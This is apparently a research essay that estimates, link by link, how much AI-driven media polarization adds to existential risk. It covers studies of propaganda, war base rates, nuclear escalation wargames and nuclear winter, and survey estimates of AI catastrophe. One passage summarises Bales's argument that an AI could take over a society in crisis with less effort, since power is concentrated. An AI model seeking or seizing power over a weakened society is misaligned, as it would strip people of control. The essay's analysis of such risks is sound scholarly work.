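During the 1994 genocide, militias, soldiers and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of Rwanda's Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, urged its Hutu listeners to join in. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's terrain as a natural experiment. A hill can block the signal to one village but not to the next, regardless of how violent the villagers are. He compared each village's estimated reception with the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in the violence there.

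"Propaganda and Conflict: Evidence from the Rwandan Genocide" reports that participation in the genocide was 12 to 13 per cent higher in villages with one standard deviation more coverage from the radio station RTLM. It attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10 per cent of the total. The station accounted for a larger share of those in militias, about 22,000 of 77,000 people. About 16,000 of these came from spillovers, as more people joined militias where neighbouring villages could hear the station. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, had no effect.

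Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34 per cent of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of people had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and at other people's houses. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop each morning, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding radio reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of participation in villages outside the sample. Nyseth Brehm found no significant association when she analysed larger districts.

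These objections leave the 10 per cent estimate plausible but far from settled. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make an effect look smaller than it was. A cause responsible for a tenth of participation might also add little to a prediction if local leaders and neighbours mattered much more, as interviews suggest they did. Straus, whose work Danning cites, interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. He also found that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing.

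Even if it is right, the station did more than make Hutus hate Tutsis. It also told them that the government wanted the killing, would not punish it and would treat anyone who refused as an accomplice of the enemy. Such broadcasts can change behaviour without changing feelings, but only when the state already supports the violence.

### Facebook in Germany and Myanmar

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Their data cover 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. In weeks when users posted more about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, attacks rose most in places with many Facebook users. Posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

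Müller and Schwarz tested whether Facebook was a cause by examining periods when it was unavailable. The relationship disappeared during both nationwide Facebook outages and local internet failures. The local result deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Their summary statistics imply that severe local failures affected only about 300 of nearly 500,000 municipality-weeks. At the average rate of 0.007 attacks per municipality per week, those weeks would include about two attacks, or more if the failures struck larger towns. The nationwide outages are better evidence because they occurred in about nine weeks and affected every municipality.

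A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), used a different source of variation, a German law requiring platforms to remove illegal content. It found that the law reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Two of its three researchers also wrote the earlier paper, so an independent team should repeat the work. Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spreads hostility that has other sources and pushes some people who already feel it into violence. They don't claim that Facebook creates hatred "out of thin air".

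Myanmar is the most famous case, but the evidence there is weaker. The army's campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, drove nearly 700,000 people out of the country, and according to TIME, UN investigators accused Facebook of a "determining role". Samet and colleagues surveyed 4,280 people across the country in 2018 and found Facebook users less intolerant of other ethnic and religious groups than non-users. But the users were also younger, more urban and better educated, so the survey doesn't show that Facebook made anyone more tolerant. A stronger reason to doubt that Facebook was decisive is that the army, rather than civilian mobs, did most of the killing, and it had carried out similar campaigns in 1978 and 1991–92, before Facebook existed.

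Tähtinen, in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, used mobile phone coverage to estimate where people in Myanmar could reach Facebook. She found no association between access and ethnic conflict, except for suggestive evidence that access was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict connected to the Rohingya crisis. In another version of the paper, she found that access reduced conflict on average. Results that change this much between versions can't support a confident claim in either direction.

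### Why violence at home is a poor guide to war abroad

A social media feed that pushes one person in a million into violence could cause hundreds of attacks without affecting any decision about war. One angry person with petrol can commit arson, but a great-power war requires a government to order its forces to fight, and the people who give that order have intelligence briefings, military advisers and a lot to lose.

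The violence in these studies also had a ready target nearby. Danning summarises research on radio in Nazi Germany, where propaganda increased antisemitic acts in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them elsewhere. An analyst would therefore need to know which hostility the feeds strengthen. Americans who hate the other party have no obvious reason to attack China, and might even think the real enemy is at home.

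The study by DellaVigna and colleagues, also in Danning's summary, is the closest to hostility between states. Croats in villages with better reception of Serbian radio were more supportive of extreme nationalist parties. This is evidence that foreign broadcasts can harden national feeling after a war, but the researchers measured party support, which is still several steps from a new war.

### Diversionary war

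An old theory holds that leaders in trouble at home start fights abroad to unite the country behind them. The standard example is Argentina in 1982, when an unpopular military government invaded the Falkland Islands. Studies of many countries have found less support for the theory. *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (Leeds and Davis, 1997) examined 18 industrial democracies and found little connection between a leader's domestic difficulties and the start of international disputes. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office increased.

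One explanation is that rivals see the danger and avoid giving a troubled leader an excuse for war. Another is that a leader who might soon lose office can't risk a failed war. Both explanations would apply more to a fight with a nuclear power than to a quick strike on a weak state, so the diversionary argument is probably weakest for the war in C.

Partisan hostility should make diversion even less attractive. In *Partisan polarization and international politics* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick found little evidence that international threats have major effects on domestic polarization. If an outside enemy no longer unites the parties, a president gains less by starting a conflict abroad. The finding also makes it less likely that a correlation between division and conflict arises because foreign threats change the level of division.

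### Weaker checks and weaker mandates

Myrick bases her own argument for the link on accountability. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), an interview about her book, she says that democracies have usually done well in foreign affairs because voters, legislatures and opposition parties constrain their leaders, and that polarization weakens these constraints. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a president responding to a crisis with an adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris and half imagined Donald Trump. People tended to approve of the response if the president belonged to their party and to disapprove of the same response if not.

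A president in this position has less to fear from a bad decision, since supporters will approve and opponents will object whatever happens. Myrick thinks the 2026 war with Iran fits this pattern. Intervention in the Middle East conflicted with Trump's "America First" platform, but a large majority of Republicans supported it, and he entered the war without real constraint from Congress or the public.

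She also describes a slower route from division to war. Republicans in Congress openly undermined Barack Obama's nuclear negotiations with Iran, and one senator wrote to Iranian leaders that a later president could easily reverse any deal. Obama made the agreement without bipartisan support, and Trump withdrew from it. Myrick asks whether a less divided Congress could have produced an agreement that lasted and prevented the war, but she calls this a thought experiment and hesitates to draw a direct connection.

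Division can also restrain a leader. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of Kenneth Schultz's 2017 article, *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy*, one of his concerns is that presidents will find it harder to take risky initiatives, including the use of force, without bipartisan support. Schultz considers this bad for American foreign policy, but it could reduce the risk of great-power war. Howell and Pevehouse (2005) provide some support in *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force*, where they found that American presidents undertook major military operations less often when the opposing party was stronger in Congress.

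The two effects are compatible. A polarized Congress will tend to approve what a president from the majority's party does and resist what a president from the other party does. Greater hostility might therefore make war more likely when one party controls both branches and less likely when control is split, so the average effect could be close to zero. Neither Myrick's experiment nor the study of past operations can show whether the two effects cancel, because the experiment measures public approval and the study mostly covers operations against much weaker opponents.

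Political division could also affect how foreign governments judge America. One of Schultz's remaining concerns is that America has difficulty making commitments to allies and adversaries when policy swings between parties. If Beijing doubted that a divided America would defend Taiwan, it might take a risk that it would otherwise avoid. But Myrick notes that American parties disagree less about foreign policy than parties do in many other democracies, and that both still support defence spending and competition with rival great powers. China could therefore find Americans united on policy towards it despite their other disagreements. In the running example, this weakens the link between partisan hostility and a war with China, though shared hostility towards China might itself be dangerous.

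### Fakes in the India–Pakistan fighting

An early test of whether synthetic media can lead directly to war came in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers fought for 88 hours. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts this as their sixth militarized crisis since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes the level of false and misleading information as unprecedented.

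Neog's *A Live-Streamed Crisis* describes fabricated videos of India's prime minister and foreign minister apologising to Pakistan, and a fake recording of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. But much of the false information needed no AI. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, Indian television channels falsely reported that India had invaded Karachi, and some added that its army had entered Islamabad and bombed Lahore. Khan's *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (2025) also stresses that mainstream newsrooms helped spread propaganda.

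The title of Khan's article suggests that false information brought the two countries close to disaster, but none of these accounts identifies a military or political decision that the false information changed. Neog writes that official rebuttals were too slow to keep up with viral posts, and that this could confuse the signals governments send each other, but she finds no evidence that governments lost control of information. The false reports about Karachi on Indian television show why the public can be badly misled while leaders are not, since Pakistan's government could find out for itself whether its largest port was on fire.

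A fake about intentions would be harder to check. If a recording seemed to show India's prime minister approving a nuclear strike, Pakistani officers could not disprove it by direct observation and might have only minutes to decide. One hoop test for the claim that a fake changed a decision is whether there is evidence that the fake reached decision-makers before they had better information. Historians may eventually find such evidence about May 2025, but governments rarely publish their deliberations within a year or two.

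False information could also affect escalation by changing public opinion. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on an earlier account in which past crises ended because each side trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. Invented victories could make an ordinary compromise feel humiliating, but they could equally make it easier to stop fighting, because both publics might believe their side had already won. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) reports that fighting intensified sharply late on 9 May, and that the United States and others then pressed for a ceasefire. This sequence does not clearly support either possibility.

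AI played a larger part in later wars involving Iran. EDMO's *The First AI War* reports that invented scenes of a destroyed Tel Aviv appeared soon after Iran's missile strikes in June 2025. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* suggests that the American war with Iran in 2026 may be the first in which generative AI had a key role in the information war. An expert interviewed by Euronews (2026) said that many of the images exaggerated Iran's military successes. RSIS's *Inside Iran's Information War on the US* describes an Iranian strategy of feeding adversaries information to steer their decisions in Iran's favour. These sources document how much material there was and what its makers wanted, but they don't show that any American or Israeli leader acted on it.

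### How often great powers fight

To turn these arguments into a risk difference, an analyst needs the baseline probability of a great-power war. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war between great powers has become much rarer as part of a long decline in violence, and credited trade, democracy and changing moral attitudes. Several statisticians and political scientists replied that 70 or 80 years without a huge war is too short to establish a trend.

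Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. He found that long quiet periods are common even in a model with a constant risk of war. The peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically convincing evidence of a change. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, found no trend in the timing of major conflicts over 2,000 years. They also showed that a few enormous wars account for so much of the killing that an average from a peaceful period can be badly misleading.

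In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller objected to counting wars without considering how many pairs of countries could have fought. After correcting for this, he found no general decline in the rate at which states start conflicts, apart from a fall after the Cold War. He also found no evidence that wars had become less likely to grow once they began. Pinker can fairly answer that he never claimed a catastrophic war was impossible, and that a trend can be real before it is statistically certain.

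Whether war has become less likely since 1945 depends partly on which wars one counts. There were two world wars in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. At that rate, the probability of no world war in the next 81 years is e^(−81 × 2/130), or about 29 per cent, so the absence of one is unremarkable. But if we count all wars between great powers from the Crimean War onwards, including two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union, there were nine in the same 130 years. At that rate, the chance of at most one since 1945 is only about 2 per cent. Great powers therefore seem to fight each other less often, although wars cluster and there are now fewer great powers. The evidence that the largest wars have become less likely is much weaker.

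The base rate for a war between the United States and China or Russia is about 12 per cent per decade if the Korean War counts and much lower if it does not. Nuclear deterrence is a reason to lower the estimate further, though not to a very low figure, given the rivalry over Taiwan and Ukraine. A baseline of 4 per cent per decade, with a range from 1 to 12, seems reasonable.

### What forecasting systems can predict

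Conflict forecasts are an alternative to counting past wars. ViEWS, a system developed by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, issues monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead. Like similar systems, it combines many statistical models and relies heavily on a country's recent history of violence. This approach works well for identifying where fighting will continue, because countries at war this month are usually at war next month.

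War is much harder to predict in a country that has been at peace. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) found that the topics of newspaper articles provide some warning when a country has no recent violence. Sudden escalation is also hard to predict. *United They Stand* (Vesco and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition run by the ViEWS team to predict changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa. Combining the entries improved the forecasts, but large changes remained hard to anticipate.

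These systems learn mostly from civil wars, of which there are many each year. They can't learn what precedes a war between nuclear-armed great powers because no examples exist. Danning also cites a 2010 study by Ward and colleagues, which found that variables with a statistically significant relationship to the start of conflict often do little to predict it. A significant correlation between polarization and conflict would therefore not show that measuring polarization helps predict war.

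### From war to a large nuclear exchange

The most direct estimate of D given C comes from *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2024), which reports 15 wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which both sides could use nuclear weapons. Three ended in a general nuclear exchange. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the team playing China feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule.

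Three games out of 15 is 20 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. Players might also take more risks than real leaders because nobody dies when they make a mistake, or fewer because they are not exhausted, frightened or afraid of being overthrown. The games also began with a major invasion, whereas a war can count as C with 1,000 battle deaths and end before either side is desperate.

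Estimates from history are lower but equally uncertain. India and Pakistan have been through six militarized crises without using nuclear weapons, including the 1999 fighting over Kargil, which killed about a thousand soldiers. If the crises were independent and equally dangerous, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of nuclear use would be 39 per cent per crisis. China and the Soviet Union also fought on their border in 1969 without using nuclear weapons. But these leaders were fighting over limited stretches of territory, whereas a failed invasion of Taiwan might threaten a government's survival.

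Other forecasters have estimated how likely first use is to lead to a larger exchange. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave an 18 per cent probability that a nuclear weapon would hit London if nuclear fighting between Russia and NATO had already killed at least one person. A strike on London is only a proxy for D, which requires at least 100 explosions, but the estimate suggests that the group did not regard full escalation as inevitable.

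Estimates of the probability of nuclear war from all causes provide a check on this route. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 per cent probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 2.4 and 0.5 per cent per decade. In *How Likely Is a Nuclear Exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), Luisa Rodriguez averaged historical estimates, expert surveys and forecasts and got 0.38 per cent a year for those two countries alone, or nearly 4 per cent per decade. If a great-power war has a probability of 4 per cent per decade and a tenth of such wars lead to D, this route contributes 0.4 per cent. That is compatible with the superforecasters' 0.5 per cent if most of the danger comes from great-power war, and it is well below the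 other two estimates.

A fair best guess for this link is therefore 10 per cent, as in the running example, with a range of 3 to 30 per cent. The upper end allows for the wargame being roughly right, and the lower end for most wars staying limited. Partisan hostility might also affect this link if a president feared looking weak to supporters, but there seems to be no evidence for estimating that effect.

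### Smoke, harvests and famine

A large nuclear exchange would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people through blast, fire and radiation. It could become an existential catastrophe mainly through its effects on everyone else. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how nuclear war would affect the food supply. Their smallest war uses 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, the minimum number for D. It puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and kills 27 million people directly, and about 255 million more could starve within two years. A war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 larger weapons produces 150 million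 tonnes of soot. Food production from crops and fishing then falls by about 90 per cent within a few years, and more than 5 billion people could starve.

Both famine figures are based on the assumption that countries stop trading food and adapt very little. People could adapt by eating grain now fed to animals, planting hardier crops or growing seaweed, although they might organise this badly just after a nuclear war.

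Physicists also disagree about the soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from one explosion in detail and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to affect the climate for long. Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to produce the firestorm that destroyed Hiroshima. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the climate effect depended strongly on how much material burned. Better data on cities could narrow this disagreement, but not most of the others about the chain.

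Even the worst scenario leaves more than a billion people alive. *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) identifies Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as places that could probably still feed their populations. Extinction would require another disaster, such as a deadly pandemic or a second war among the survivors. For most nuclear exchanges, E therefore depends on whether civilisation would recover.

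### Would a collapse be permanent?

Past collapses were not permanent, but Kasirzadeh replied that today's world is more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. The best version of this reply is that a collapsed society may need help from others that survived. When palace societies around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed about 1200 BCE, the Greeks lost the ability to write for some four centuries. They recovered it by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived. If every region collapsed at once, none could teach the others. Modern regions also depend on each other for fuel, medicines and computer chips, so a place that escaped the bombs could still lose much of its industry.

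Suppose that five separate regions survive a war and each has a 50 per cent chance of eventually rebuilding an industrial civilisation. The chance that none succeeds is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, if their fates are independent, but 50 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore strongest if connections between the regions make their chances of recovery depend on the same things.

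But once a collapse stops ships and networks, a failure in Europe can no longer spread to New Zealand, and each region has to find its own way to rebuild. Global connections have also placed books, tools, seeds and trained engineers on every continent, so knowledge is much harder to lose everywhere than it was in ancient Greece. Covid-19 supports both the objection and the reply, because it spread quickly and world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, but by 2021 output was above its previous level.

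The historical record is also limited because no past society had to recover from a global loss of sunlight. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of its people, but the survivors still had their farms and their climate. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks recovery is likely, but he also worries that people starting again will find less coal near the surface than the first industrialists did. Survivors would have scrap metal and working examples of many machines, and could try repeatedly to rebuild over thousands of years.

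Kasirzadeh's reply is therefore only a weak reason to expect a modern collapse to last forever. She also mentions a more modest version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential. The evidence fits that version better, and a war that killed billions would be worth preventing even if humanity recovered.

### An estimate for the last link

Nobody has observed E, so its probability has to come from judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave an 8 per cent probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 per cent. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction through nuclear war by these figures gives a rough estimate of the chance that a war that deadly would cause extinction, about 7 per cent for experts and 2 per cent for superforecasters.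 Many exchanges that qualify for D would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. If only one in four killed at least that many, the estimates for E would fall to about 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. Including permanent collapse as well as extinction would raise them somewhat.

Ord gives nuclear war a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. Extending the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 figures gives a 5 to 22 per cent chance of a large nuclear war in that time. Together, these estimates imply that between 0.5 and 2 per cent of such wars would end in existential catastrophe. The two sources are not independent, because people who study existential risk draw on the same books. The surviving billions and the island refuges are reasons to favour the lower end. The best guess here is 0.5 per cent, with a wide range of 0.05 to 5 per cent because we know so little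 about recovery.

### Ranges for the later links

For the link from hostility to war, suppose that crossing B's threshold could lower the probability of a great-power war by as much as a quarter or raise it by as much as a half. With a baseline of 4 per cent, that is a change of between −1 and +2 percentage points. Myrick's evidence on weaker accountability justifies a best guess above zero, but only slightly, given the evidence on insecure leaders and divided government.

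| Link | Best guess (median) | 90 per cent range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C: severe hostility to great-power war | 0.2 percentage points | −1 to 2 | About 0.3 |
| C to D: war to large nuclear exchange | 10 percentage points | 3 to 30 | About 13 |
| D to E: exchange to existential catastrophe | 0.5 percentage points | 0.05 to 5 | About 1.3 |

The link from partisan hostility to great-power war is the least supported in the chain, because existing research does not settle whether more hostility makes war more or less likely. The first row implies roughly a two-in-five chance that it makes war less likely. The last link has a wider range in proportion to its size, and nobody can test it directly, but its direction is clearer because a large nuclear exchange could hardly improve humanity's prospects. A study of many past crises between rivals could help with the first link if it recorded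 how divided each country was beforehand.

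## Put the assessment together and decide what it supports

An analyst can now replace the invented numbers in the running example with the four ranges drawn from evidence. The estimated contribution is then well below one in a million per decade, and it may be zero or negative.

### Low, central and high results

Multiplying the four best guesses gives the central result, and multiplying the four upper ends gives the high one. The low result is the lowest possible product, which combines a large effect of AI in media on hostility with a calming effect of hostility on war. Multiplying the four lower ends would instead give a small positive number, because the first two are both negative.

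| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (hostility) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B to C (war) | −0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Product: A to C | −0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| C to D (nuclear exchange) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Product: A to D | −0.0003 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |
| D to E (existential catastrophe) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Contribution per million decades | −15 | 0.02 | 30 |

The low and high results each require four extreme values at once. If the errors in the links are independent, the 90 per cent range for the contribution is only about −0.5 to 1.2 in a million. If the errors are fully shared, the upper end is 30 in a million.

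A funder should use the mean, which is higher than the central result. With independent errors, it is the product of the four means:

0.03 × 0.003 × 0.13 × 0.013 ≈ 0.00000015, or 0.15 in a million per decade.

That is about a seventh of the invented figure. The contribution is negative if exactly one of the first two links is negative. The first link has a 20 per cent chance of being negative and the second a 40 per cent chance, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. This means there is a 44 per cent chance that today's AI in media makes existential catastrophe slightly less likely by this route.

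### Which link matters most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and measures how much the result changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend it for models that nobody can check against real catastrophes, because an error in an input matters less if large changes to that input hardly affect the result. The table below shows how the result changes as each link varies across its range while the other three stay at their means.

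| Link that changes | Contribution at the lower end | Contribution at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −0.10 in a million | 0.51 in a million |
| B to C | −0.51 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| C to D | 0.035 in a million | 0.35 in a million |
| D to E | 0.006 in a million | 0.59 in a million |

The link from hostility to war affects the result most. The last link's range spans a factor of 100, but that link can't change whether the result is positive or negative.

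A finding about a single link could raise the mean tenfold only if it fell outside the range for that link. Even raising the link from hostility to war to the top of its range would multiply the mean by less than seven. A tenfold fall is easier to imagine, since strong evidence that survivors of a nuclear war would almost always rebuild could lower the last link from 1.3 to 0.13 per cent. Evidence that hostility restrains presidents almost as much as it frees them could also lower the second link from 0.3 to 0.03 percentage points.

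Researchers can't get that second kind of evidence by counting wars. Suppose 4 per cent of crises become wars when a country is united and 6 per cent when it is divided, which is about as large an effect as the range allows. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 1,900 crises of each kind, and great powers have had far fewer. A useful study would have to measure something more common than war, such as whether leaders rejected a compromise.

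A tenfold increase is more likely to come from effects that the chain leaves out. On the mean estimates for the first two links, AI in media raises the probability of a great-power war by 0.009 percentage points, about 0.2 per cent of the 4 per cent baseline. Ord roughly guesses that great-power war, through all routes, adds 1,670 in a million to existential risk per decade. If that contribution rose in the same proportion, AI in media would add almost 4 in a million, about 25 times the mean for the nuclear route.

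### A shorter route through weak institutions

Partisan hostility could also leave a government less able to deal with a pandemic or a dangerous AI system. Bales develops the second possibility, arguing that an AI would need less ability to take over a society already in crisis and would risk less by trying, so an AI with a weaker drive for power might still try. Concentrated power would make things worse, because a usurper could capture most of it in one strike. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more widely spread. He accepts that a run of crises might also make people warier of AI, but he doubts that this would outweigh the lost capacity to respond.

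This route has two links, from media to hostility and from hostility to a worse response. The second acts on a danger that exists anyway:

contribution = effect of media on hostility × proportional increase in the danger × size of the danger

Ord's estimates come to a risk per decade of about 10,000 in a million from unaligned AI and about 3,300 in a million from engineered pandemics, based on 1 in 30 over the century for the latter. The proportional increase of 1 per cent is again a placeholder, because nobody seems to have measured it.

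| Route | Calculation | Contribution per million decades |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war and nuclear exchange | Product of the four means | 0.15 |
| Worse response to dangerous AI | 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 | 3 |
| Worse response to an engineered pandemic | 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,300 | 1 |
| Total | | About 4 |

The shorter routes make up more than 95 per cent of the total. The placeholder could be much too high without changing which route is largest. Hostility would need to raise the danger from AI by only 0.05 per cent, from 10,000 to 10,005 in a million, for the route through AI to equal the one through nuclear war. But hostility might also lower that danger, because a divided legislature could fail to fund a reckless race just as easily as it could fail to pass a safety law.

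The size of the AI route depends on how dangerous one already thinks AI is. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.38 per cent by 2100, or about 490 in a million per decade. On their figure, the route adds 0.15 in a million, the same as nuclear war does. The risk-factor argument was meant to work without assuming that AI might escape human control, but its largest number here comes from that worry. Someone who doesn't share the worry should also reject most of the total.

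### Published estimates of direct AI risk

The most useful current figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. They answered separately for a scenario where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Progress since the survey makes the first scenario look less likely.

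An older survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several statements, including one by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

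| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | More than 10 per cent of people die | By 2100 | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | More than 10 per cent of people die | By 2100 | 10% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |

The first two rows come to about 2,700 and 14,000 in a million per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century. These figures are for a much milder outcome than E. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. Even if only one in a hundred of these catastrophes were existential, though, the direct risk would still be roughly 180 to 900 times the 0.15 in a million from the chain through nuclear war.

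The direct estimates are also unreliable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), two ways of asking researchers when AI would be able to do human work gave medians more than 69 years apart. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. The estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a public Harvard event gave a median of about 50 per cent on a similar question.

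Answers from language models vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's question to 241 models, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models were trained on much of the same writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10 per cent is right.

An analyst also shouldn't simply add the chain's contribution to a direct estimate. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, so their estimates for AI may already include wars and pandemics that AI made worse.

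### Three claims that need different evidence

Calling a harm a risk factor requires evidence that it raises the probability of catastrophe on balance, and that the effect shown at each link is the cause assumed at the next. For AI in media, the evidence leans that way, but there is a 44 per cent chance that the best-studied route has the opposite effect, which is too uncertain to state as a finding.

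Calling a harm "a large risk factor" requires comparing it with other risk factors. On the figures above, AI in media adds about 4 in a million per decade, compared with Ord's 1,670 in a million for great-power war, and almost all of that 4 comes through a placeholder. The evidence does not support calling AI in media a large risk factor.

"Reducing this harm is the best way to lower existential risk" also requires knowing what the remedy costs, how likely it is to work and what the same money could do elsewhere:

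risk removed per dollar = contribution × expected share removed / cost

Suppose a foundation has $50 million, and a campaign costing that much would have a 10 per cent chance of persuading the platforms to change their feeds. On average, the campaign would remove a tenth of the contribution through nuclear war, or 0.015 in a million. The foundation could instead fund better crisis communication between Washington and Beijing, which acts on a later link in the chain. Great-power wars that turn nuclear contribute 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.013, or about 68 in a million per decade, whatever caused them. If better communication made such wars 1 per cent less likely to turn nuclear, it would remove about 0.7 in a million, about 45 times as much as the campaign would.

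Both projects depend on the same last link, whether civilisation would recover, so the foundation can rank them despite the enormous uncertainty about that link. But if it also counts the two routes through weak institutions, the campaign removes about 0.4 in a million, which makes the projects nearly equal, and the decision then depends on the placeholder.

Forecasters can estimate how likely a remedy is to work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus in which professional forecasters judge whether particular confidence-building measures would succeed, starting with those between the United States and China. A foundation should want similar forecasts for changes to feeds, since a remedy that companies will reverse within a year is worth little.

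Jackson and colleagues also note that a model of any kind can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. A rough or lower-bound estimate may be enough to decide which remedy to try first, while a regulator enforcing a limit on risk may need conservative assumptions and an upper bound.

### Whether any social ill would qualify

Bales thinks a plausible route to catastrophe deserves attention when the stakes are this high, but plausible routes are easy to find. For example, high rents could keep young people from buying homes, resentful voters could elect a reckless president, and the president could mishandle a crisis over Taiwan, leading to a war that turns nuclear. If plausibility were the test, housing policy and nearly everything else a government does would count as existential risk policy.

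Bales's comparison with NASA only partly supports his case. Engineers who list the ways a spacecraft could fail have a finite set of parts to check, and they have to rank the failures because a spacecraft has limited room for backup systems. Society has no finite set of parts to check, and his method does not rank the harms it finds.

Experts also have trouble narrowing the list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Even with practical countermeasures, they put all 24 above 5 per cent. The list stays long partly because the study's examples of catastrophic harm included both a million deaths and losses of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a risk can count as catastrophic in this study without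 being close to existential.

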